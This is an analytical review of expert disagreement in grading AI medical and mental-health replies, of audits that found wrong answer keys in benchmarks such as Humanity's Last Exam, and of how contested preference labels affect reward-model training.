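To find where the variation came from, Borgohain and Mariathas coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and modelled each verdict as the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the physician, an adjustment for the criterion and a remainder. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance, the criterion for 15.8% and the remainder for 81.8%.

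The physician's share, which measures rater offset, is small. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about seven percentage points in how often physicians say "met". When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

The criterion's share mostly reflects that some criteria are easier to meet than others. A criterion that nearly every reply fails has a large effect on the verdicts but causes little disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the measure.

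Borgohain and Mariathas call the remaining 81.8% "case-level" and treat it as noise in the physicians' judgement. Some of it would come from a physician's particular reaction to a particular case, and some from verdicts that would change on another day. But because their model has no term for the case itself, the 81.8% also includes differences that the physicians agree about, such as one reply being plainly better than another.

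The disagreement rate can be used to roughly separate disagreement between physicians from differences between the replies they judged. The variance between verdicts on the same case is half the rate at which two physicians differ, or about 0.11, which is 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Physicians' general leniency accounts for 2.4 percentage points of that, so disagreement specific to the case makes up a little under 60% of the variance. The remaining 23% or so comes from differences between replies that physicians agree on. Case-specific disagreement is still by far the largest component, though smaller than the headline number suggests.

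Disagreements between doctors were hard to predict. A model that used surface features, such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion, ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing. None of the 300 possible comparisons between medical specialties showed a significant difference. Doctors did, however, disagree much more when the patient's question was missing context.

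The quality of the reply also mattered, though less than it first seems. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the average share of "met" verdicts and found that disagreement followed an inverted U, with physicians agreeing most about very good and very bad replies. Disagreement was 1.9% where more than 94% of the verdicts were "met", and 38.5% where fewer than half were. That lowest band mixes middling replies with terrible ones, so the finding that physicians agree about very bad replies depends on the fitted curve.

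Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that part of the curve comes from how the quality score is calculated. If two physicians split, their average is one half, so disagreement itself pushes a reply towards the middle of the quality scale. The curve explained 8.3% of the variation in disagreement, on a measure similar to a share of variance, but only 3.0% when they left the verdict in question out of the quality score. Middling replies do seem to divide physicians more, but whether a reply is middling is a weak predictor of whether any two physicians will differ on it.

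### Three psychiatrists and one strict standard

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 replies that four AI models gave to invented messages about mental health. The messages varied in severity and in how directly the writer described the problem. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, the psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, with 5 always the best score.

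Jafari and colleagues report the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation for a single rater. They treat values below 0.40 as poor, and every factor fell below that line:

| Factor | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
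| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

Correlations can be low even when raters give similar scores. The two harm factors averaged between 3.9 and 4.8, so most replies scored near the safe end and there were few real differences between them for the psychiatrists to agree on. That alone lowers the correlation, just as kappa falls when nearly every dog passes its eye examination.

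The psychiatrists did disagree widely, however, on boundaries, which covers how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI model and recommends professional help. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, or 92%. Rater A gave a 4 to 170 replies, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, which is below chance level. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low. But a constant gap between raters can also make alpha negative. Suppose one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2. They differ on every item, while two scores drawn at random from all their scores differ only about half the time, so alpha is close to −1 even though neither rater reverses the other's ranking. Rater C's scores hardly varied, so they cannot have been systematically low where the others' were high.

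In interviews after the scoring, the psychiatrists explained their priorities. A looked first at whether a reply could hurt someone and was satisfied if it avoided this. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. C stressed culture and how little information a model has about its user. C gave high marks for boundaries only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

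Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical philosophies that further training or discussion could not reconcile. But the psychiatrists were also partly disagreeing about an unclear rubric. A 4 on boundaries requires a "clear role statement", which favours C's reading. The description of a 2 combines having no disclaimer with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, so a reply that lacks a disclaimer but does not overstep has no obvious score. Clearer wording might have settled this part of the disagreement without changing anyone's view of psychiatry.

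C was strict about boundaries and empathy, but not about harm. The rubric gives a 5 to replies with no foreseeable harm, so on the scale as written, C rated the replies safest of the three raters and B rated them most dangerous. Jafari and colleagues instead read C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw the most danger.

The interviews are useful but leave room for doubt, because the psychiatrists gave their reasons after the fact and the researchers were looking for explanations of patterns they had already found. B also noted that each rater had to imagine the person who would receive the reply, and might imagine someone different. Raters could therefore disagree even if they shared the same philosophy, which makes some of the items ambiguous as well as contested.

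### Why the two medical studies differ

The psychiatrists' scores for boundaries differ mainly because some raters score consistently higher than others. Subtracting each rater's average would close most of the gap between A and C on that factor. It would barely reduce disagreement in HealthBench, where physicians have similar averages but differ over which replies should pass.

The two studies' designs explain some of this. HealthBench used narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply contains a particular piece of advice, while the psychiatrists rated broad qualities on a five-point scale, which leaves more room for personal habits. One unusual rater can also dominate the results in a group of three but has little effect in a group of 186.

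The 2.4% reflects only a physician's overall leniency across all criteria. A physician who is strict about one criterion and lenient about another would look average, and C showed this kind of pattern. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician a separate standard for each criterion, this new term accounted for about half of the 15.8% previously attributed to the criterion, while the 81.8% stayed the same. With these separate standards included, physicians' standards account for perhaps a tenth of the variance in HealthBench. Neither study had anyone judge the same reply twice, so neither can show how much of the remaining variance comes from individuals judging inconsistently.

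### Is disagreement worst where the stakes are highest?

Jafari and colleagues argue that their psychiatrists disagreed most on the most safety-critical replies. They measured disagreement by mean absolute deviation, which is how far the ratings lie from their average, in points on the five-point scale:

| What a bad reply might do | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|
| Reinforce hallucinations | 0.602 |
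| Support suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Support self-harm | 0.566 |
| Go along with delusions | 0.564 |
| Reinforce hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Encourage avoidance (anxiety) | 0.492 |
| Support continued drug or alcohol use | 0.482 |
| Reinforce obsessive behaviour | 0.475 |
| Reinforce a distorted body image | 0.469 |
| Punish behaviour linked to ADHD | 0.461 |

The paper's text ranks suicide and self-harm above every other category, but hallucinations rank higher by a tiny margin. A reply that feeds a hallucination can be dangerous too. Addiction and eating disorders are a bigger problem for the argument, since both can kill yet rank near the bottom.

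Jafari and colleagues also compare suicide directly with ADHD and find a gap of 0.137 points, with a 95% interval from 0.024 to 0.256. But ten categories form 45 possible pairs, and a comparison between one of the highest and one of the lowest will often look significant by chance unless the researchers chose it in advance. Disagreement did not rise steadily with severity, as it was 0.552 for high-severity messages, 0.497 for moderate ones and 0.512 for mild ones.

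The best evidence for the claim comes from the ten most disputed replies. Seven of them concerned suicide or self-harm, although those topics made up only a fifth of all replies, and six of those seven answered high-severity messages. So certain replies about suicide divided these psychiatrists sharply, even if the average difference between topics was small. With three raters, one person's views about how an AI should handle a crisis could account for much of this disagreement.

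HealthBench gives the claim little support. Disagreement rates across its seven themes ranged only from 19% to 30%. The rate for emergency referrals was 25.8%, slightly above the overall rate, but physicians disagreed more about whether a reply sought enough context (30.0%). The biopsy results are evidence against the claim, because invasive cancer, the most dangerous diagnosis on the list, produced the most agreement.

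High stakes could make disagreement worse in some cases. A rater's cut-off depends on which mistake seems worse, for example missing a suicidal person or sending someone who is merely sad to a crisis line. If raters weigh those mistakes differently, raising the stakes may push their cut-offs apart. This matters only for items near the cut-off, not for a large tumour or an explicit plan for suicide, which any rater would place far beyond it.

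Experts can agree fairly well on suicide risk, as a study devoted entirely to that subject shows. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user, with three clinicians rating each conversation on five aspects of safety. In most of the conversations, the user showed some risk of suicide. The three clinicians were unanimous on 74.7% of the 450 resulting items, and alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.147 for all the psychiatrists' scores together.

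The two alphas are not strictly comparable, and several conditions favoured agreement here. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and they trained together and received feedback as they went. They filled in a 30-item form about fairly specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot gave a suitable crisis line. Under the rubric, failing to mention being an AI is less than ideal but unlikely to cause harm, which settles the question that divided A and C. A clinician may think that too lenient and still apply it the same way as the others.

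When these clinicians did disagree, the most common split, in 27.5% of the differing pairs, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. This can happen easily because the rubric puts a reply in the worst category for a single serious fault. If one clinician notices that the chatbot never asked about suicidal thoughts and another overlooks it, they can give the same reply opposite ratings.

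## Wrong answers in expert-written frontier questions

The physicians and psychiatrists had no answer key, so researchers could only compare their judgements with one another. The hardest exam questions for AI models do have a key, and a wrong key should be corrected no matter how many experts accept it. An expert's disagreement does not prove that the key is wrong, because the expert may be mistaken or the question may have two readings.

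The answer key for one physics question about starlight is wrong. Two observers in relative motion see the same four stars at different angles, and the task is to find the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two of the stars. The key gives −√2, but the fraction can't be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. According to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the person who wrote the key had the right formula but made an arithmetic error at the end. The correct answer is 2 − √2, or about 0.59, and an AI model that gave this answer was marked wrong.

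The question comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge. Several teams have since audited the exam, and all found many faulty questions.

### How Humanity's Last Exam was made

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) when leading models were already scoring above 90% on older tests. Contributors submitted each question with its answer, and leading models tried to answer it. A question advanced only if the models got it wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that met this condition. Experts then reviewed those questions and cut them to 2,500, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities.

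A failure screen keeps only the questions that chosen models get wrong. This is an easy way to find difficult questions, but it can also let through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model fails whenever its answer differs from the key. An easy question with a wrong key could pass the screen because the models answered it correctly.

Only the human reviewers could catch such a mistake, and they did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. The rule was practical, since an hour on each of 13,000 questions would have taken one person more than six years of full-time work. But it meant that long solutions, which give their writers more chances to make a mistake, got the least checking.

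### Two estimates for biology and chemistry

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 text-only questions and combined a literature-searching agent with independent specialists. The audit found that 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points) directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research, while published research supported about half. The remaining fifth or so were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence.

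Ríos traces the high error rate to how the exam's makers selected questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its own checks.

The exam's organisers, Phan and colleagues, then revised their paper and gave lower figures, with an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the exam overall and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The 18% becomes 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question.

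Much of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore comes from the rule for flagging a question. Suppose three experts review each question, and each wrongly objects to a correct key 5% of the time. If one objection is enough to flag a question, 14% of the correct keys get flagged. If two are required, fewer than 1% do. But requiring two also misses more wrong keys, because only one of the three experts may notice a subtle mistake. If each expert has a 40% chance of spotting a wrong key, at least one will spot it 78% of the time, but at least two will do so only 35% of the time. So 18% could be too low an estimate of the share of keys that are wrong, and 25% could be too high.

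The organisers say the one-dissenter rule is close to FutureHouse's approach, and 25% is just below FutureHouse's interval. The rest of the difference may come from the choice of questions, since the organisers included health, or from the kind of evidence. A literature search may find an obscure paper that contradicts the answer key and that an expert doesn't know about, but that paper may be mistaken or may have studied slightly different conditions.

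Both figures measure disagreement and are not strictly error rates. FutureHouse counted conflicts with published research, and the organisers counted conflicts between experts and the key. Someone has to work through a question and show why its key is wrong to establish an error.

### Sound, repaired and undecided questions

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) attempted this for the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. The team at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, put all 2,500 questions through several rounds of expert and model-assisted review. It found 668 questions sound without changes, repaired 1,143 and left 689 undecided.

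Many of the 1,143 repairs changed the written explanation that accompanies an answer, so more than 27% of the exam may have correct answers. Models never receive that explanation and graders don't use it, so faults in it don't affect scores.

The changes in models' scores give a rough idea of how many repairs mattered. GPT-5.2's score rose 38.0 percentage points, from 14.4% to 52.5%, on text-only questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the question or the answer. On all text-only questions, it rose just under 10 points, from 33.4% to 43.3%. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 26% of the total (9.95 / 38.04). The same calculation gives 26% for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. So the reviewers changed something that could affect the score in about a quarter of the text-only questions.

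Some of those changes were to notation. Among the repaired computer science questions, formatting or notation caused 95% of the faults in the question wording. Faults in the answers were more serious. In every subject the team repaired, the answer was simply wrong in most of these cases, from about 70% of answer faults in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine.

One of the incorrect answers concerned a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The correct location is the midbrain, which contains the cells where that nerve begins, and this is a matter of anatomy rather than clinical opinion.

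Another repair is more debatable. Some AI systems generate text faster by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. The question was what share of words the target should accept if the same model plays both roles. The original answer key was "less than 1", because the hardware performs the two calculations slightly differently and the results may not match exactly. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 1, the theoretical value, and recorded the old key as incorrect. But if the question did not specify theory or real hardware, it was ambiguous, and the old key fit the hardware reading.

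Zhai and colleagues classed 689 questions as undecided because settling them would take non-standard assumptions, an authoritative outside reference or knowledge their reviewers lacked, or because the experts still disagreed. They also limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought others could check the result. Among questions that failed the first check in engineering and the humanities, reviewers marked roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers as uncertain. An undecided label therefore often reflects the limits of the audit, and many of those answer keys may be correct.

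The rise in scores is also only weak evidence that the repairs are correct, because AI models' answers to the questions helped reviewers spot suspicious keys and draft new ones. Experts made the final decisions, but if several models share a misconception, it could end up in a new key and raise their scores.

### The physics audit

In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues, a Yale-led team, published an audit of six physics benchmarks, including the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own fields and sorted the apparent failures by cause.

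In a model error, the question and key are sound and the model is wrong. In a grader error, the model is right but the marking program rejects its answer. For example, one question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls. The model answered P/(3√6) and the key gives √6P/18. These are equal, but the program compared how the expressions were written and gave no credit. A benchmark error is a fault in the question or the key. Examples include wrong keys, such as −√2 for the starlight question, and questions that nobody could answer as written. One asks how long an electron took to reach a detector and offers three times to choose from, but gives no distance, speed or timing.

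The scores below are for GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model. Each is an average over four attempts, except the first CritPt score, which is an average over five. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
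| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |

For HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, the auditors examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every time in a separate run. The run allowed up to five attempts on HLE-Physics and PHYBench but one on the other two. Of these 250 questions, the auditors attributed the failure to benchmark errors on 143, to grader errors on 95 and to the model on only 12.

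Of the 98 HLE-Physics questions that the model failed, 86 (88%) were faulty or had a faulty answer key. The error rate for the whole set is unknown because nobody audited the 104 questions on which the model succeeded. If all of those were sound, the rate would be 43% (86 out of 202), and any faults among them would raise it. Even 43% is far above the organisers' figure of 15.4%, partly because Ansari and colleagues also counted ambiguous wording and missing assumptions. HLE-Verified also casts doubt on many physics questions. Among those that failed its first check, reviewers accepted only 30% of the question texts as valid and marked most of the others uncertain.

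Auditing only the failures also affects the corrected score. The team dropped the 86 faulty questions, all of which the model had failed in the audit run. GPT-5.6-Sol's original score of 47.3% on 202 questions equals about 95.5 correct answers. If none of those were on the dropped questions, they would make up 82% of the remaining 116 without any regrading. The reported 78.7% is slightly lower, so removing questions can account for the whole rise.

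Removing questions that have no valid answer is reasonable, but a question whose wrong key the model happened to match would have stayed in, so 78.7% is probably somewhat too high. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after the removal cover different questions. But they say the dropped questions were not simply too hard for the model, which had often solved them correctly and been marked wrong because the key was wrong.

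CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, avoids this problem because specialists checked all 50 questions, regardless of how the model had done. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 of those and dropped one. The same grader marked the answers before and after, so the rise in the model's score from 61.0% to 87.2% comes from the changes to the questions and answer keys. The main weakness is that only one specialist reviewed each question.

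CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, had the largest gap between reported and corrected scores among the expert-written benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on 70 challenges. The Yale team had the specialists to review 56 of them. The official answers are secret, so the reviewers worked out their own. Marked against these answers, the model scored 82.6% before the team repaired any questions and 87.5% after the team repaired 19 and dropped two.

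Most of the gap on CritPt therefore came from grading, and faulty wording added only about five points. The 14 missing challenges cannot explain the gap, because even if the model had failed all of them in the original test, it would have scored only 40% on the other 56. The fault in the original grading is harder to identify. Ansari and colleagues suspect that the marking program rejected equivalent answers, a problem they found on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. But they changed the grader and the answers together, so some of the secret answers may also be wrong.

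Many of the CritPt repairs added something the writer had taken for granted. One challenge was to find the lowest energy of a magnetic model, but the question didn't say which of two common conventions to use for the spin of a particle. The choice changes the energy by a factor of four. The repaired question states the convention.

Two reviewers independently examined 196 of the 250 failed questions and disagreed about the cause of failure for 56 of them (29%). In 34 of those cases, one blamed the question or answer key and the other blamed the grader, so both thought the model might well be right. In another 19, one blamed the question or answer key and the other blamed the model. A third reviewer settled each disagreement, but some of the counts in the table are probably still off by a few. Reviewers also saw a preliminary assessment written by an AI model, which could have influenced them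 in either direction.

After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol still got fewer than two of its four attempts right on 45 of the retained questions. On one question from Humanity's Last Exam, it correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves.

### Hard and easy questions side by side

An audit of only the questions that models get wrong cannot show whether the questions they get right are any better. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) compared the two groups in *BioEVAL*, a bioengineering test of 380 multiple-choice questions written by specialists from 22 research groups. After 21 models had taken the test, the organisers picked the 20 questions with the fewest correct answers, each answered correctly by at most three models, and 20 that every model had answered correctly. They shuffled the 40 together and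 sent them to specialists, who did not know which were which.

The specialists recommended changing or removing 16 of the 20 hardest questions, compared with 5 of the 20 easiest. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 800 times. Individual reviewers voted to keep a question unchanged 36% of the time for the hardest group and 78% for the easiest.

Most of these faults were probably ambiguities rather than wrong answer keys. The reviewers in Ye and colleagues' study often blamed ambiguous phrasing, more than one defensible answer, or superlatives such as "least important", which can be hard to settle without more context. They recommended revising 14 of the hard questions and removing only two.

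The study is small and took questions only from the two extremes, so it cannot show how the share of faulty questions changes in between. It does show that reviewers find fault more often with questions that models fail, even when the reviewers don't know that the models failed them. Of the easiest 20 questions, 5 also needed work, which suggests that specialists looking for problems will find some in any set.

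### Why failure screens collect errors

Researchers can measure the effect on a large scale with photographs, because people can check tens of thousands of them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection in which each picture is labelled with the object it shows. People had already relabelled the whole set twice, so Guo could apply different failure screens and count how many wrong labels each one let through.

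Four quantities describe a screen:

- π is the share of all items that have a wrong label.
- f is the share of all items that survive the screen, meaning that the chosen models get them wrong.
- c is the share of wrongly labelled items that survive.
- θ is the share of survivors that have a wrong label.

Out of N items, πN have wrong labels, and πcN of those survive. The total number of survivors is fN. Dividing one by the other gives

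θ = πc / f

The share of wrong labels rises whenever wrongly labelled items survive more often than items overall (c > f).

According to the more thorough of the two relabellings, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Guo ran 66 image classifiers, which are models that name the object in a picture, and kept only the images that all 66 got wrong. This left 1,892 images (3.8% of the set), and 61% of them had wrong labels.

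Rearranging the formula gives the share of wrongly labelled images that survived:

c = θf / π = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 ≈ 0.21

For correctly labelled images, the same calculation is 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889, or about 0.017. So the screen kept roughly 21% of the wrongly labelled images (about 1,150 of 5,550) and 1.7% of the correctly labelled ones (about 740 of 44,450).

The screen removed 79% of the wrongly labelled images because at least one classifier had given each of those images the same wrong label as the original annotators. This can happen when two kinds of object look alike, so agreement between a model and a key does not prove that the key is right.

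Stricter screens raise the share of wrong labels further. When Guo required only one classifier to fail, a quarter of the images passed, and 28% of those had wrong labels. By the same formula, about 63% of the wrongly labelled images passed that screen, compared with about 20% of the correctly labelled ones. Requiring more classifiers to fail removes a much larger share of the correctly labelled images than of the wrongly labelled ones, because with 66 models there is a good chance that one will recognise a difficult object.

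Only 11% of the images that remained at the end were what a benchmark maker would want, correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier could name. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, so a classifier might have named another object in the picture.

The exact figures depend on who does the relabelling. The two relabellings agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of images, and the second found that 15.7% of all labels were wrong, and 69% of those among the survivors. The rise is steep in both relabellings, and it was steeper on some other image sets than the ImageNet results would predict. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, only 0.8% of the labels were wrong, but 7 of the 13 images that survived one of the strictest screens were mislabelled. The best classifiers almost never fail on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, so few of those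 survive. If the same holds for exam questions, faulty questions should make up a growing share of models' failures as the models improve, and GPT-5.6-Sol's results on HLE-Physics fit that pattern.

The formula shows how Humanity's Last Exam could have ended up with many wrong keys even if its contributors were careful. About 19% of the attempts (13,000 out of 70,000) got past the models. If 5% of the submitted keys were wrong and 90% of those questions passed the screen, then 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.19, or about 24%, of the questions that reached the reviewers had wrong keys. The 5% and the 90% are invented, and the human review must have removed some of the errors. But a rate like FutureHouse's does not mean that nearly a third of the contributors got their own questions wrong.

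Selecting questions that models fail picks out questions people disagree on, as well as questions with wrong official answers. Guo also tested VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. Guo calls an official answer "disputed" if fewer than half of the ten people gave it. About 19% of all the official answers were disputed, but among the questions that all six test models failed, 66% were. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong. If people describe a coat as "blue", "navy" and "dark blue", no answer may reach half, and a model that gives an uncommon but acceptable answer will fail. A developer who keeps only the questions that models fail will therefore collect questions with wrong official answers, ambiguous questions and questions people disagree on, and can't tell them apart from the failures alone.

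### Screens that did not concentrate errors

ImageNet-A is an exception. It contains only photographs that one kind of classifier got wrong, yet about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. After this screening, people selected the photographs that clearly showed a single object, which probably removed many of the bad labels.

The screen was also less selective for mislabelled images than its low pass rate suggests. It let the classifier choose among only 200 kinds of object instead of the full 1,000, which reduced the number of images that passed without making the screen any better at picking out mislabelled ones. When Guo applied a similar rule to ordinary ImageNet pictures, only 2.3% passed. From that rate alone, Guo's fitted curve predicted that 60% of the pictures that passed would have wrong labels, but the measured share was 24%.

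The 10% is uncertain because it comes from one annotator who looked at 200 images and could not decide on 60 of them. The true share could be from 7% to 37%, depending on how one counts those 60.

AdVQA, a set of picture questions that people wrote to fool models, is another exception. Guo expected more disputed answers there than in VQA v2 but found fewer, 10.5% against 19.2%. This may be because AdVQA's makers had removed questions that annotators judged invalid, although Guo proposed this explanation only after seeing the result.

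Checking answers after the screen does not always work so well. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a strong classifier failed at every level of zoom, and it excludes 2,280 pictures that were removed for debatable labels. Even so, none of the accepted answers is correct for 32% of its images from ImageNet. Checking an advanced physics or chemistry question is harder still, because a reviewer may need hours to derive the right answer.

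Some items remain difficult after their labels have been carefully checked. Guo tested 36 models on 5,735 ImageNet pictures that at least 50 of the 66 earlier classifiers had failed, and the models scored 22%. According to both relabellings, 444 of those pictures showed the labelled object and nothing else from ImageNet's list. The same models scored only 44% on these, even though the labels were correct.

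## How contested labels weaken a classifier or reward model

A specialist can correct a wrong answer key, but when raters split 60 to 40 over two chatbot replies, there may be no mistake to correct. Training on that pair can still harm the model if the split is treated as a clear win for one reply. The amount of harm depends on why the raters disagreed and how the model learns from their judgments.

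### From votes to reward gaps

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of d = r_A − r_B gives reply A a chance P = 1 / (1 + e^−d) of being preferred. If a share q of the raters chose A, the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −q ln P − (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

Its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the gap widens, is simply P − q. If the model gives A a lower chance than the raters' votes imply, the gradient is negative and training widens the gap. If the model gives A too high a chance, training narrows it. The gap settles where P = q, which means

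d = ln(q / (1 − q))

If raters split 95 to 5 on a pair, the gap should therefore be ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94. For a 60 to 40 split, it should be ln(0.60 / 0.40), or 0.41.

If each pair carries only its majority label, q is 1 for both and the gradient is P − 1. This is negative at any gap, so every training step widens the gap. Training widens small gaps faster, since the gradient is −0.40 at a gap of 0.41 but only −0.05 at 2.94. A model that can memorise its training pairs will drive both gaps past 2.94, and the 60–40 pair will look as one-sided as the 95–5 pair. If the label comes from one random rater instead, there is a 40% chance that the model will learn to prefer the less popular reply in the 60–40 pair just as strongly.

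A model that cannot memorise individual pairs has to treat similar pairs alike, so it learns more accurate reward gaps from one random rater's verdict per pair than from a majority vote. Suppose 100 pairs each set a short reply against a long one, and 60% of raters prefer the short reply every time. With one random verdict per pair, about 60 labels favour the short reply, and the best-fitting gap is the correct 0.41. A majority vote of five raters matches the popular choice more often, on about 68 of the 100 pairs, but this raises the gap to 0.77, and larger panels would widen it further.

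Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they adjusted the confidence of trained classifiers in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. In one artificial dataset, a group of items had a true label split of 70–30, and the majority label was always the same. Adjusting the model to fit the majority labels cut the measured calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against the real spread of labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. On real datasets, adjusting the model with one randomly drawn label per item worked as well as using the full spread.

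Raters often say how strongly they prefer a reply, which could help separate close pairs from clear ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to keep only which reply won. Meta's Llama 2 required a wider gap in scores for a stronger preference, but Llama 3 dropped this requirement because it helped less as the models grew. Stated strength may also be a poor guide to what other people think. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that in HelpSteer3, a more recent preference dataset, a further annotator picked the same reply only 3.65 percentage points more often when the other annotators' preferences were strong than when they were weak. Agreement between raters seems more useful. In *ResponseRank* (2025), reward models that also received a measure of agreement did better than the plain Bradley–Terry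 model.

### What a close pair can teach

One verdict provides P(1 − P) of Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data help in estimating a quantity, about the size of the gap. That is 0.24 for the 60–40 pair and 0.0475 for the 95–5 pair, so a verdict on the close pair is about five times as informative. This is because votes are more sensitive to the gap near an even split. Moving the gap from 0 to 1 raises A's share from 50% to 73%, while moving it from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95% to 98%.

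Yet picking the more popular reply 95% of the time takes a majority vote of about 65 raters on the close pair and only one rater on the 95–5 pair.

This looks like a contradiction, but the size of a gap and its direction are separate questions. With n verdicts, the uncertainty in the estimated gap, measured as a standard error, is roughly

1 / √(n × P(1 − P))

With 65 verdicts, the standard error is 0.25 for the close pair and 0.57 for the clear one. The close pair's estimate is more than twice as precise, but its gap is only 0.41, which is 1.6 standard errors from zero. The clear pair's gap is 2.94, more than five standard errors from zero. Twenty verdicts on the close pair would be enough to rule out a gap anywhere near 2.94, but not to establish which reply people prefer. A majority label for the close pair therefore records a doubtful preference and omits the fairly certain finding that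 the gap is small.

Individual raters also waver on close pairs. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same replies twice, three days apart, and chose the same one in 68% of 75 comparisons. We would see that rate if each person picked their usual favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Consistency was low where they had first called a reply only "slightly better", and the researchers left those pairs out of their later tests. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows a theoretical advantage for clear pairs too, deriving sharper bounds on a reward model's errors by assuming that human preferences are clear.

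### Random error can leave the ranking intact

Labels can be very noisy near a dividing line without misleading a model about where the line is. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, worked out when this holds for yes-or-no labels. Let η be the chance that an item's label would be "yes" without rater error, and let f be the chance that a rater flips the label. The flip rate may differ from item to item, but for any one item it is the same for both labels. The chance η′ of a recorded "yes" then satisfies

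η′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2f)(η − 1/2)

As long as f is below one half, (1 − 2f) is positive, so η′ and η are always on the same side of one half. Errors move the recorded votes closer to an even split, but the more likely label stays the same, so the best possible classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the clean labels.

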